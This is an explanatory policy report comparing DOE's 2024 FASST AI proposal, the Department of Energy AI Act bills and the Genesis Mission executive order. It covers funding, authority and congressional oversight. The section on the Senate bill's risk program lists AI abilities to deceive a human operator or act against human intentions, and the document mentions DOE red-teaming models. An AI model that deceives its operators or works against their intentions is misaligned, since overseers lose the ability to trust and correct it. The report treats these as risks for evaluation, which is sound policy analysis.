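# FASST, the Department of Energy AI Act and the Genesis Mission: President, Congress and a national AI program

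## The 2024 FASST proposal and the rules it depended on

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) was a program that the US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed in 2024 to build AI models for scientific research, energy and national security. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, gives the same department a similar job. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, a launch notice from NETL, a DOE laboratory. FASST's backers asked Congress for a law and dedicated funding and got neither, whereas the Genesis Mission began with an executive order. The two are otherwise similar enough that comparing them helps show how far a president can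 take a national AI project alone, and who can then hold the people running it to account.

### DOE and its laboratories

DOE does a good deal besides energy. It is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, cleans up contaminated sites, keeps the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, lends to energy projects and pays for much of the nation's basic research in physics and chemistry. Its regular funding for fiscal 2026 came to $49.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026). (The service is Congress's own nonpartisan research staff, and a federal fiscal year runs from October through September.)

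Much of DOE's research takes place at 17 national laboratories, and the department's Office of Science oversees ten of them. Congress gave that office $8.24 billion for fiscal 2024, including about $1 billion for its scientific computing program (Congressional Research Service, *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*, 2024).

DOE owns the laboratories, but contractors run 16 of the 17. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo 2026) traces this arrangement to the Second World War, when the government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to develop the atomic bomb. Many people thought then, as many do now, that the government was too inflexible an employer to recruit and keep scientists. Contractors are exempt from many of the federal limits on pay and hiring. They also get access to sensitive government and company data that ordinary suppliers don't. In return,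 federal rules require them to be objective and free of conflicts of interest, and forbid them to use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. These relationships can last for decades; the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

This arrangement lets DOE put physicists, classified data and supercomputers to work on a national AI project without founding a new institution. But most of the people doing the work are a step removed from the department that is accountable to Congress for the money. Gallo lists the quality of agencies' oversight and the drift of such centers into new kinds of work among the issues that concern Congress.

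### What a president can do without a new law

Congress usually authorizes and funds a federal program in two steps. An authorization is a law that establishes the program or sets a ceiling on its funding. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a given sum for a given purpose. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that an authorization supplies no money and that neither law guarantees the other. Congress can authorize a program and then give it nothing, in which case the agency generally cannot pay for it with money meant for something else. Congress can also fund a program whose authorization has expired. Its own rules discourage this, and a member may object on the floor, but the House can waive the objection. Once the appropriation becomes law, the agency may spend the money.

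An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). An order cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and the next president can revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes one series of reversals. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's in 2009. Congress can prevent such reversals by codifying an order, which means writing its content into a statute that only another statute can undo.

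A president can still tell DOE which of its existing programs to favor, make its offices work together, and assign its staff and computers to new problems, as long as the statutes behind those programs allow it. The detailed terms of the annual appropriation determine how much money DOE can spend on these priorities.

Under the *FY 2024 General Provisions*, the terms that the Department of Energy (DOE) printed in its budget request for that year, DOE must give the appropriations committees 30 days' notice before it changes any program's funding by more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever is less. It may not create a new program by shifting money, or use its funding to issue a request for information about a program that Congress has not funded. The energy secretary can waive these terms if following them would pose a substantial risk to health, the environment, welfare or national security,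 but must notify the committees within three days.

These thresholds are negotiable. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative General Provisions* would raise the threshold for notifying Congress to $25 million or 25 percent, which would let DOE move considerably more money before it had to give notice.

### The AI program DOE already had

Congress had given DOE an AI program more than three years before FASST was announced. Section 5501 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, now 15 U.S.C. 9461, requires the energy secretary to run a research program on AI across the whole department. The program covers AI for large simulations, computer hardware built for AI, standardized datasets and trustworthy AI systems, including their "safety and robustness". The secretary must also make the laboratories' supercomputers available for this work, upgrade them where necessary, and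 review DOE's policies for managing risk in AI projects. Universities, laboratories and companies can receive awards.

This list closely resembles FASST, so DOE arguably needed no new legal permission for most of what it later proposed. FASST differed in scale. Section 5501 authorized $200 million for fiscal 2021, $214 million for 2022, $228.98 million for 2023, $245 million for 2024 and $262.16 million for 2025, or about $1.15 billion in all. It set no amount for later years, so the funding authorization ran out on September 30, 2025.

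The program did not expire with it. The secretary's duty to carry out the program has no end date, and Congress can keep appropriating money for it under the rules that Saturno describes. The ceilings also did not cap everything DOE spent on AI, because the Office of Science has its own statutes to rely on. DOE asked for $455 million for AI projects in fiscal 2025, 53 percent more than it spent in 2023, according to *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service. That implies spending of roughly $300 million in 2023, well above the $229 million in section 5501.

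### What DOE proposed

David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, announced FASST at an AI exposition in Washington on May 7, 2024. He asked the audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", as Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* reported. He was describing a foundation model, a large AI model that learns from a broad body of data and that researchers can adapt to many tasks.

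Later that month Rick Stevens, head of computing at Argonne National Laboratory and one of FASST's architects, gave DOE's scientific computing advisers what he called a "sketch of a plan". It listed 11 possible foundation models, for subjects from particle physics to the electric grid, and perhaps another to combine their output for research across disciplines.

The official roadmap followed on July 16. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described a four-part plan whose aim was now "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". DOE and its laboratories would build these systems with universities and companies.

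The first was AI-ready data. DOE's particle accelerators, X-ray light sources and neutron sources produce enormous quantities of measurements, and Stevens said that DOE would have to reorganize its holdings before a model could train on them. For example, a laboratory would have to convert the records of a neutron-scattering experiment, which show how neutrons bounce off the atoms in a material, into tokens, the small units of data that such models process. The Department of Energy (2024) asked which kinds of data it should convert first in its request for public comment, published on September 12.

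The second part of the proposal was a new generation of energy-efficient AI supercomputers. DOE already had Aurora, an exascale machine at Argonne that can perform a billion billion calculations a second and was designed with AI research in mind. But Stevens estimated that building the FASST models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers. DOE would then have to buy more machines or turn away other scientists.

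Under the third heading, safe, secure and trustworthy models, DOE meant to build foundation models and study how such models behave. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE in charge of nuclear weapons, was already doing some of this work. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, it was red-teaming AI models, which means attacking them on purpose to find out what harm they could do. In the September notice, DOE asked what should guide such tests, particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

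The last part of FASST was applications. DOE's favorite example came from a partnership with Microsoft that used AI to design a battery material containing 70 percent less lithium. That work predated FASST, and Axios called it a proof of concept. DOE also planned to apply AI to the electric grid and to modernizing the nuclear stockpile, for which it could train models on classified data.

DOE presented FASST as a public project that would use AI "for the public good" and build a national capability to serve the 40,000 scientists at its laboratories and other American researchers. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, government, industry and scientific partners would be able to use the prepared datasets to train and test their own models. DOE also promised insight into the properties of large AI systems, to promote safety, security, trustworthiness and privacy. By September, it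 had not decided how open the results would be, since a hostile government might also be interested in the models. That month it asked the public how to weigh the benefits of releasing them against the risks to national security.

### The case for a government effort, and the doubts

DOE warned in its fact sheet that "certain strategic areas" of the government's AI capability lagged industry while foreign adversaries were investing at scale (quoted in Dabbs, 2024, *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*). Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that FASST would take on problems that private companies would not or could not invest in. Stevens told the advisory committee, "The private sector is not going to do the lifting for science." He said that DOE had talked to the companies and that they were interested but could not afford it.

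This last claim deserves some caution, because Stevens was relaying private conversations in support of a program he had helped design, and companies' interest in science could change quickly. The argument from data seems stronger to me than the argument from companies' budgets. DOE holds classified records and experimental results that no AI company has, and someone inside the government has to decide who may train on them.

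If, as Stevens said, the richest AI companies could not afford this work, $455 million for all of DOE's AI projects would not cover it either. Divyansh Kaushik, a vice president at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, thought FASST was arguably the most important AI initiative of the Biden administration, but he called the $455 million "a starting point" and told Axios that the job would arguably take tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional staffer whom the laboratories had briefed in 2023 said they had discussed support on that level.

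According to FYI, Stevens also expected DOE to need about 2,000 more staff, with around 100 people to develop and evaluate each model. He expected it to need enough computing capacity for about 200,000 researchers to use the finished models every day.

Kaushik also warned that if DOE alone held the models trained on classified data, an adversary who broke into one of them would have "a single point of attack" from which to extract secrets. Paul DeCotis, of the consulting firm West Monroe, welcomed government leadership but told Utility Dive that AI needed a sound structure for governance and compliance. Under the governance heading in its September notice, DOE asked how to work with industry and civil society and what public-private partnerships should do, but it did not ask who outside the department should check its work.

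### What DOE could start with the money it had

Stevens told the advisory committee that Biden's 2023 order gave DOE a mandate to pursue FASST's objectives, but only with existing appropriations. Within that limit, DOE continued red-teaming models and running its supercomputers. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024) also lists AI test beds, workforce training and a partnership with the drug company BridgeBio on cancer drugs. But DOE described these as foundations for FASST, and most of what it added under the FASST name in 2024 was planning: the announcement, the roadmap and the request for comment.

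The Department of Energy worded even its request for comment carefully, calling FASST a "proposed" initiative and asking how it could "leverage existing assets". The wording may partly reflect the budget terms that restrict requests for information about unfunded programs, although the department could also have pointed to section 5501 as a program that already existed.

Comments were due on November 11, 2024, six days after the presidential election. In December the Department of Energy (DOE) cited "overwhelming public interest" and reopened the comment period until February 17, 2025, four weeks into the next administration. DOE's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) still described FASST as proposed.

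The full program needed new money. The Department of Energy AI Act, a Senate bill of July 2024, would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for it. That was more than five times what DOE had requested for all its AI projects and more than a quarter of the Office of Science's budget. DOE could not free up that much money by rearranging its existing programs, and no executive order could provide it.

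## The Department of Energy AI Act and its fate in Congress

Joe Manchin, an independent from West Virginia who chaired the Senate's energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) on July 10, 2024, six days before DOE published its FASST roadmap. The bill would have written FASST into law. Manchin argued that using DOE's existing laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would be faster and cheaper. Murkowski also hoped AI would speed up permits for energy and mining projects in Alaska, according to the Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski's *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024). Four months later, Manchin's committee approved a version that kept most of the duties but removed almost all the funding.

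### What the energy secretary would have had to do

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have given the energy secretary 180 days to set up a centralized AI program "consistent with" section 5501, DOE's existing AI research law. The program would have covered the same areas as FASST. Unlike section 5501, the bill would have required DOE to build "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and for national security within three years.

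The bill would have required the secretary to write a strategic plan with short-term and long-term goals and an estimate of the resources needed. It set no deadline for the plan and did not require the secretary to send it to Congress.

Much of the work would have taken place at AI centers. The secretary would have chosen at least eight in a competition among the national laboratories, and each would have brought in researchers from universities and companies. Each center would have had to pick one research goal and draw up a roadmap for meeting it within seven years. Its director would have been an employee of the host laboratory, and so usually of the contractor that ran it.

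The secretary would have reported to Congress mainly through an annual account of the "progress, findings, and expenditures" of each program. DOE's AI work is scattered across many offices, so a yearly record of the spending would have been useful in itself. The secretary would also have had to send Congress a plan for emerging technologies every two years. The office responsible for these technologies already existed, under Helena Fu, but the bill would have established it in statute, making it harder for a later secretary to close.

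All of these reports would have come from the department that Congress was trying to oversee. The bill did not assign an auditor or an outside panel to check them, although Congress could still have held hearings or asked for an audit.

### The risk program

The bill also would have required a program to "evaluate and mitigate safety and security risks" from AI. The energy secretary would have consulted the secretaries of defense, homeland security and commerce, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency. The only product the bill specified was a taxonomy of risks relevant to DOE's work, which had to cover at least seven abilities that an AI system might have.

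Several of the capabilities listed in the bill involve dangerous knowledge: producing information that would be classified, helping with nuclear weapons information, helping to create chemical, biological or radiological threats, and writing malware. Another is the ability to undermine public trust in AI or in national security. The remaining two concern loss of control: the ability "to deceive a human operator or computer system" or otherwise work against an operator's goals, and the ability to act with little human intervention "in ways that conflict with human intentions". A separate provision called for research on alignment, which the bill defined as the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

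DOE would have had to look for these abilities in its own models as well as in other people's. The bill defined a foundation model partly by whether it did well, or could easily be made to do well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Read literally, this definition would have excluded a harmless model of neutron scattering.

The bill did not specify what DOE should do if it found that one of its models could deceive its operators. It set no threshold at which DOE had to delay or withhold a model, no deadline for the taxonomy and no minimum budget for the risk program. DOE would also have been judging systems that it was required to build. A decent argument for giving it the job anyway is that few organizations outside the nuclear weapons laboratories know enough to tell whether a model is giving away weapons secrets. Fu (2024), in *Testimony of Helena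 Fu*, told the Senate committee that FASST would support the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute with "an independent ability to detect inflection points in model capabilities". That ability would not have been independent of DOE, so she presumably meant independent of the AI companies.

### What $2.4 billion a year would have covered

The introduced bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. That is near the bottom of the "tens of billions" that Divyansh Kaushik thought the job would take. Each center was to receive at least $30 million a year, so eight centers would have received at least $240 million, a tenth of the annual total. The bill reserved another tenth for education and training. At those minimums, about $1.92 billion a year would have remained for data, supercomputers, models, the risk program and everything else.

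These proportions depended on Congress appropriating the full amount. If it had provided only the $455 million that DOE requested for AI in fiscal 2025, the eight centers would still have been entitled to $240 million, more than half of the money. Training would have taken another $45.5 million, leaving less than $170 million for everything else. The minimum for the centers protected them against a small appropriation, but it would have left less for the computers and models that were the main point of FASST.

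The secretary also had to hire and train at least 500 new researchers, about a quarter of the extra staff that Argonne's Rick Stevens had expected DOE to need.

### The September hearing

Manchin's committee, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, took up the bill at a hearing on September 12, 2024, published as *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). Manchin said that private companies were making great progress but that fields such as nuclear security and genomics did not yet have "an established commercial market". He submitted a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. All five design or make computing hardware, and the bill directed DOE to buy high-performance computers.

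Manchin also showed the committee a chart of China's and the United States' shares of high-quality research papers. He described the figures as AI capabilities, saying that China had "37 percent more capabilities", against 13 for the United States. China's larger share of papers may be a reason to worry about American science, but it does not show which country had the better AI systems.

Kaushik, who testified at the hearing, had made a more modest case for the bill in July. He told Axios, in *Manchin's new AI research bill* (2024), that if Congress was going to invest so much in AI at DOE, it would be great for the laboratories "to be talking to each other".

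John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, made the sharpest criticism. He called research into advanced computing critical and did not attack the AI program itself, but he said DOE and its laboratories had "failed to take the China threat seriously". He cited a report by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm, that the Chinese Communist Party had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals who worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021.

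Barrasso also described a failure of oversight. In 2020, Congress ordered a study of counterintelligence at the laboratories, and the contractor MITRE delivered an unclassified report in April 2023. According to Barrasso, the energy secretary then classified the report, and DOE refused Barrasso's request to reverse the decision. If his account is right, the public may not learn very much from a law that requires DOE to report on itself.

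### The smaller House bill

Representatives Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced their own Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act (H.R. 9671) on September 18. Bonamici told Nextgov, in *House bill looks to expand Energy's AI research and development* (2024), that it would "support safe AI innovation". The bill would have rewritten section 5501. The name FASST does not appear in its text, which is available in *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and bills.

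The House bill authorized $300 million a year for fiscal 2025 through 2030, or $1.8 billion over six years. The annual amount was an eighth of the Senate bill's, only 14 percent more than section 5501 already authorized for 2025, and roughly what DOE had spent on AI in 2023. The *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup* fairly described the bill as one that "codifies ongoing activities". It required at least two AI research institutes instead of the Senate bill's eight centers, and it allowed, but did not require, DOE to hire more AI researchers.

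The House bill also called for a taxonomy of risks but did not list any, so an energy secretary could have complied without considering deception or loss of control. But it required DOE to issue guidance on the ethical, safe and responsible conduct of research at its laboratories, and the Senate bill had no close equivalent. It also tied DOE's policies on managing AI risk to the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's main standards agency.

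The two bills would have given Congress different information. The House bill required DOE, within a year, to send its strategic plan to the House and Senate committees that oversee its research and to notify them of substantial changes, but it did not require an annual report. The Senate bill required annual spending figures but did not require DOE to share its plan. Congress would have needed both the plan and the spending figures to tell whether DOE was spending the money as planned.

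The House Science Committee approved the bill by voice vote on September 25. According to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members added several amendments, including one from Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, requiring an assessment of how new data centers affect the public's electricity supply. MacKenzie's *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee* quotes Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who saw "no reason policymakers can't get it done this year."

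### The Senate committee takes out the money

The Senate committee approved S. 4664 on November 19, two weeks after the presidential election, and replaced the whole text. The version the Senate printed on November 21 no longer contained the $2.4 billion authorization, the $30 million minimum for each center or the 10 percent share for training. It still required at least eight centers and 500 new researchers.

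The committee kept the annual report and the risk program. It added two risks to the taxonomy: vulnerability to hackers who compromise a system's data, and any "emerging or unforeseen risk" that the secretary identified. It also required at least one center to work on applied energy and told the secretary to consider spreading the centers across the country.

A new section dealt with foreign visitors, the subject of Barrasso's complaint. It stated that the laboratories had given about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their sites, information or technology in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. DOE's counterintelligence office would have advised the laboratories on risky visitors from certain countries. Every three months, the secretary would have told Congress how many such visitors each laboratory admitted, how often the office gave advice and how often a laboratory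 acted against it. This oversight would have been more pointed than the annual AI report, because it would have shown Congress when the contractors were ignoring DOE. The section authorized "such sums as may be necessary", and no other part of the new text authorized any money.

No explanation for the cut is on record. The committee reported the bill "Without written report", according to the legislation tracker LegiList, and committees normally explain their amendments in that report.

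The closest thing to an explanation for removing the authorization is a remark Manchin made at the November 19 meeting. He said he was "particularly proud" of the AI bill, then warned that he would not let bills that cost the government money advance until someone found a way to pay for them (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation*, 2024). He did not name those bills. If he counted a large authorization as a cost, removing it would have let his own bill proceed.

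A quantum computing bill that the committee approved at the same meeting somewhat supports this reading. The substitute text of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy Quantum Leadership Act of 2024* (2024) contained spending figures, including up to $175 million a year for research, but that money was to come from amounts already authorized for DOE. But authorizing money doesn't by itself spend it, so Manchin may have had other bills in mind. I think cost is the most likely explanation, but this is a guess.

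Congress could still have funded the program, as it kept funding DOE's five quantum research centers after their authorization ran out in 2023, according to Fu's testimony. But the AI bill lost an agreed funding target for the appropriations committees and a guaranteed minimum for each center. An energy secretary with little interest in the program could have opened eight poorly funded centers and still complied with the law.

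### How both bills ended

The Senate bill went onto the calendar as number 631 on November 21, but the Senate took no further action on it. The House bill got no further than the committee vote in September, according to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Both bills died when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, though neither had lost a vote. The Senate committee had sent its bill forward, along with dozens of others, only six weeks before the end of the session, and its chief sponsor was leaving office.

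AGORA correctly lists the Senate bill as "now defunct". A bill does not carry over from one Congress to the next, so a member who wants to revive it has to introduce it again. Some websites still describe the bill as pending. For example, a March 2026 update to *U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance AI Research and Innovation* (Werner, 2024) wrongly states that it "continues to move through the legislative process".

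Both versions of the Senate bill cited Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, in their findings. The order had put DOE in charge of work on AI test beds, security protections and assessments. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after it appeared in the Federal Register. If Congress had passed the bill, that finding would have been out of date within weeks, but the bill's duties did not depend on the order. DOE would still have had to run the risk program and report to Congress every year.

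## What the Genesis Mission order directs, compared with the bill

Ten months after revoking Biden's AI order, President Trump gave DOE much of the job described in the Senate bill, which never became law. Executive Order 14363, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), is less than five pages long. It directs DOE to build the American Science and Security Platform, a combined system of computers, data, AI models and laboratory tools, and to use it on a list of national research problems. Most of the deadlines are under nine months. Unlike the bill, the order has DOE report annually to the president instead of Congress and does not require it to test its AI systems for dangerous abilities.

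### Who is in charge

The order splits leadership of the mission between the White House and DOE. The president's science adviser provides "general leadership", issues guidance and coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body for science policy. The energy secretary carries out the mission within DOE, sets its priorities there and combines the department's resources for the mission on one platform. The secretary may pick a "senior political appointee" to run daily operations.

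Michael Kratsios is the science adviser and Chris Wright is the energy secretary. By the day of the order, Wright had chosen Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former IBM research executive, to lead the work.

Official accounts differ on who leads the mission. DOE's launch notice described it as "led by the Department of Energy". Eight months later, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described it as "led by the White House". In November, DOE's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) again named the department as leader, "in coordination with" the science adviser.

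The order can support all three descriptions. Wright can direct DOE but has no authority over NASA or the health department, and Kratsios coordinates those agencies without controlling their budgets. If medical records leaked through the platform, Wright, Kratsios and the health secretary could each reasonably say that someone else was partly responsible.

Congress can still question the people involved. AIP reported that Gil appeared before the House Science Committee in December 2025, within weeks of the order. White House aides often decline to testify, but Kratsios also directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a job that requires Senate confirmation. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026), Gil said the president and the secretary had entrusted him with being "responsible and accountable for the success of the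 mission."

### What the platform does

The order lists six parts of the platform:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI agents and other frameworks for analyzing results
- software for prediction, simulation and design
- foundation models for particular sciences
- secure access to government, company and synthetic data
- tools for automated experiments and manufacturing

FASST already centered on computers, data and scientific foundation models. The order puts more weight on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and on robotic laboratories. In materials research, for instance, a model would predict which compound has a desired property, a robotic laboratory would make the compound, and instruments would measure it. The measurements would then be used to improve the model's next prediction. The White House calls this "closed-loop experimentation".

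Some pieces of the platform already existed. In February 2026, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory showed Gil a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics trained on data from the laboratory's collider (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). Brookhaven was also using data from its accelerators to prototype the whole platform.

### How the government picks the research problems

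The energy secretary proposes at least 20 challenges in fields that include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The science adviser reviews them and works with other agencies on a longer list. Participating agencies must then use the platform for research on those challenges, as far as their budgets and legal missions allow. The secretary updates the list every year.

Gil told Brookhaven's staff that not every scientific problem suits AI yet. He looks for problems with "good data scaling laws", where a model keeps improving as it grows and trains on more data. A field with few measurements, or with records a model cannot use, may fail this test no matter how important it is.

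The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) introduced DOE's first list of challenges. One is to digitize eight decades of nuclear research. Another is to use AI to make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster and improve the cost and reliability of electricity "by up to 10 percent". Because "up to" sets no minimum, DOE could describe a very small improvement as progress toward this goal.

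Under the Senate bill, each AI center at a laboratory would have chosen one goal and planned to reach it within seven years. The order moves the choice to Washington and reopens it every year, partly to match "my Administration's research and development priorities". These changes make it easier to abandon a bad idea and to combine agencies' resources. In one of the July 2026 challenges, the health department supplies data on childhood cancer and DOE supplies the supercomputers. But a problem that takes ten years to solve could be dropped after an election. The order also gives outside scientific panels no role in choosing the challenges.

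### Which deadlines DOE met

Counted from November 24, 2025, the order's main deadlines were:

| Task | Due | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Send at least 20 challenges to the science adviser | January 23, 2026 | DOE published 26 on February 12; submission date unclear |
| Identify available computing, storage and networks | February 22, 2026 | Completion unconfirmed |
| Identify first data and models; plan how to add outside data | March 24, 2026 | Completion unconfirmed |
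| Review robotic laboratories | July 22, 2026 | Completion unconfirmed |
| Seek to demonstrate a first working capability | August 21, 2026 | DOE showed a recorded demonstration on July 22 |
| Send the first annual report to the president | November 24, 2026 | DOE published a fact sheet that day; delivery of the report unconfirmed |

DOE may have met the first deadline, since it had to send the list to Kratsios by January 23 but did not have to publish it. The next step probably ran late. Kratsios had 30 days from receiving the list to review it and coordinate a longer one with other agencies. Even if he received it only on the day DOE published it, February 12, his 30 days ended on March 14. He was still looking forward to "expanding the list" on February 12, and the White House did not announce the longer list until July 22. By November, DOE counted 33 challenges and 20 participating agencies.

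Gil told FedScoop in February, before most of the order's deadlines, that his teams were on track for those ahead. The computing inventory had some urgency, because he had also told Brookhaven's staff that the laboratories did not have enough capacity for the mission. The order did not require DOE to publish the inventory, the data plan or the laboratory review. Some secrecy is sensible for a plan that includes cybersecurity measures, but without publication outsiders cannot tell whether DOE finished the work on time.

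The demonstration came a month early. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that DOE played it as a video at a Washington summit after several delays. Users would sign in through their own institutions, choose an AI model and connect it to simulation tools and laboratory datasets. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told the audience, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today." Some attendees were disappointed that the demonstration was not live. Johney Green, who directs the Savannah River National Laboratory, looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges", which suggests that it was still unfinished.

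The order required Wright only to "seek to demonstrate" an "initial operating capability" on at least one challenge, and only if appropriations allowed. A video of the general tools is weak evidence of that capability, but DOE probably did enough to comply.

### The annual report

Wright must report to the president every year, through the science adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget. The report must cover the platform's capabilities, its integration across the laboratories, its users, research results, partnerships with companies and any further legal authority or support the mission needs.

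That list doesn't include spending or safety failures. The Senate bill would have required DOE to report its spending, progress and findings to Congress each year. DOE reports on itself in either case, but under the order its report passes through the science adviser, who provides the mission's general leadership. Congress would have had more reason to question the results because it did not run the program.

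DOE published its fact sheet for the mission's first anniversary on the day the first report was due. DOE reported 297 research projects at 369 institutions and said that Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge, had come online in less than a year. These figures describe DOE's activity but do not measure whether American research has become more productive, which is the mission's stated goal.

The fact sheet is also not the report that the order requires. There is no public confirmation that Wright delivered that report, but he could have done so privately because the order does not require publication. The order does not entitle Congress to a copy, though Congress can ask for one or require a similar report by law.

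### The terms for outside partners

Under the order, companies and universities would supply AI, data, computing power and expertise. DOE can let them use its scientific facilities or sign cooperative research agreements with them, under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share the work. The secretary must arrange these partnerships to protect federal research and "maximize public benefit".

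Before outsiders can use DOE's datasets, models or computers, they must meet uniform rules on data handling and cybersecurity and comply with laws on classified information, privacy and exports. DOE must also vet the users. The secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and policies on who owns, licenses and sells the resulting inventions.

The order leaves the content of these policies to the secretary. Suppose a company's AI agent uses government data to design a new battery material, and a robot at a national laboratory makes it. The order requires a clear policy on who owns such a discovery, but it does not favor the company, the laboratory or the public. It also does not define "public benefit" or specify how DOE should weigh it against a partner's commercial interests.

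None of these policies had a deadline. DOE announced its first agreements, with 24 organizations, 24 days after the order, on December 18, 2025 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The order allowed DOE to sign such agreements before settling its general rules on ownership.

The order's vetting rules call for "the highest standards", but DOE does not have to tell Congress how well they work. The final version of the Senate bill would have required regular reports to Congress on risky foreign visitors to the laboratories.

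### The order and the bill side by side

| | Executive Order 14363 | Senate bill (S. 4664) |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs the work | The science adviser leads overall; the energy secretary runs DOE's part | The energy secretary |
| Who chooses research goals | The energy secretary and science adviser, with other agencies; annual updates | Each AI center, with up to seven years to reach its goal |
| Who receives the annual report | The president | Congress |
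| Spending in the annual report | Not required | Required |
| Funding | None | $2.4 billion a year authorized at first; the committee removed it |
| Evaluation of AI risks | Not required; the security rules protect data and systems | A program to evaluate and reduce risks, including deception and loss of control |
| How to undo it | A president can revoke it | Congress would have had to pass another law |

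Neither the order nor the bill could have funded the program by itself. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that achieving the order's full vision would depend on Congress, other agencies and private partners.

The difference on risk is more serious. The order's security rules are meant to keep intruders out and protect sensitive data. Gil said his teams had attacked their own systems "from day one" and planned to use powerful AI for attack and defense. Such testing is a good way to find weaknesses in a network, but it does not show whether an AI agent would deceive its operators or help an authorized user design a dangerous pathogen.

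Such tests matter more once AI systems can run experiments. One of the July challenges calls for robotic laboratories that scientists can operate from anywhere in the country, and another would connect such laboratories to AI models of living things. LawAI saw the order as an opportunity to modernize oversight of dual-use research (research that people can use for harm as well as good), but the order does not require anyone to do this.

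DOE still has some duties on AI risk under its older AI research law, section 5501, and the bill's risk program was fairly weak. But the bill would at least have required DOE to consider deception and loss of control, and the annual report would have given Congress a regular occasion to ask what DOE had found.

### What the legal clauses mean

The order takes effect "subject to the availability of appropriations", and several of its tasks repeat the condition. If Congress provides no money for a robotic laboratory, the order does not allow DOE to build one. The condition also gives DOE a legitimate reason to delay or shrink a task when funds run short.

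Another clause gives outsiders no rights they could enforce in court. A university could not sue DOE under the order for missing the August deadline, and a company could not use it to demand access to the platform. Both clauses are standard in executive orders.

Neither clause exempts the mission from ordinary oversight. Congress can hold hearings, attach conditions to DOE's funding and ask the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, to investigate. DOE's inspector general can also examine the mission. Courts can still hear claims under other laws, such as those on privacy, contracts and public records.

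A statute would have been slightly easier for outsiders to enforce than the order, because courts can sometimes make an agency do what a law requires. But a plaintiff would still have had to show that DOE's failure to comply had harmed them, which is difficult when the failure is a late plan or a missing report.

The order's greatest legal weakness is that it may not last. The mission has a ten-year goal, but Trump's term ends in January 2029. Gil wants Congress to provide more money and pass a bipartisan law codifying the mission (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In November he called Genesis "a decade-long endeavor" that could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own" (quoted in Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026).

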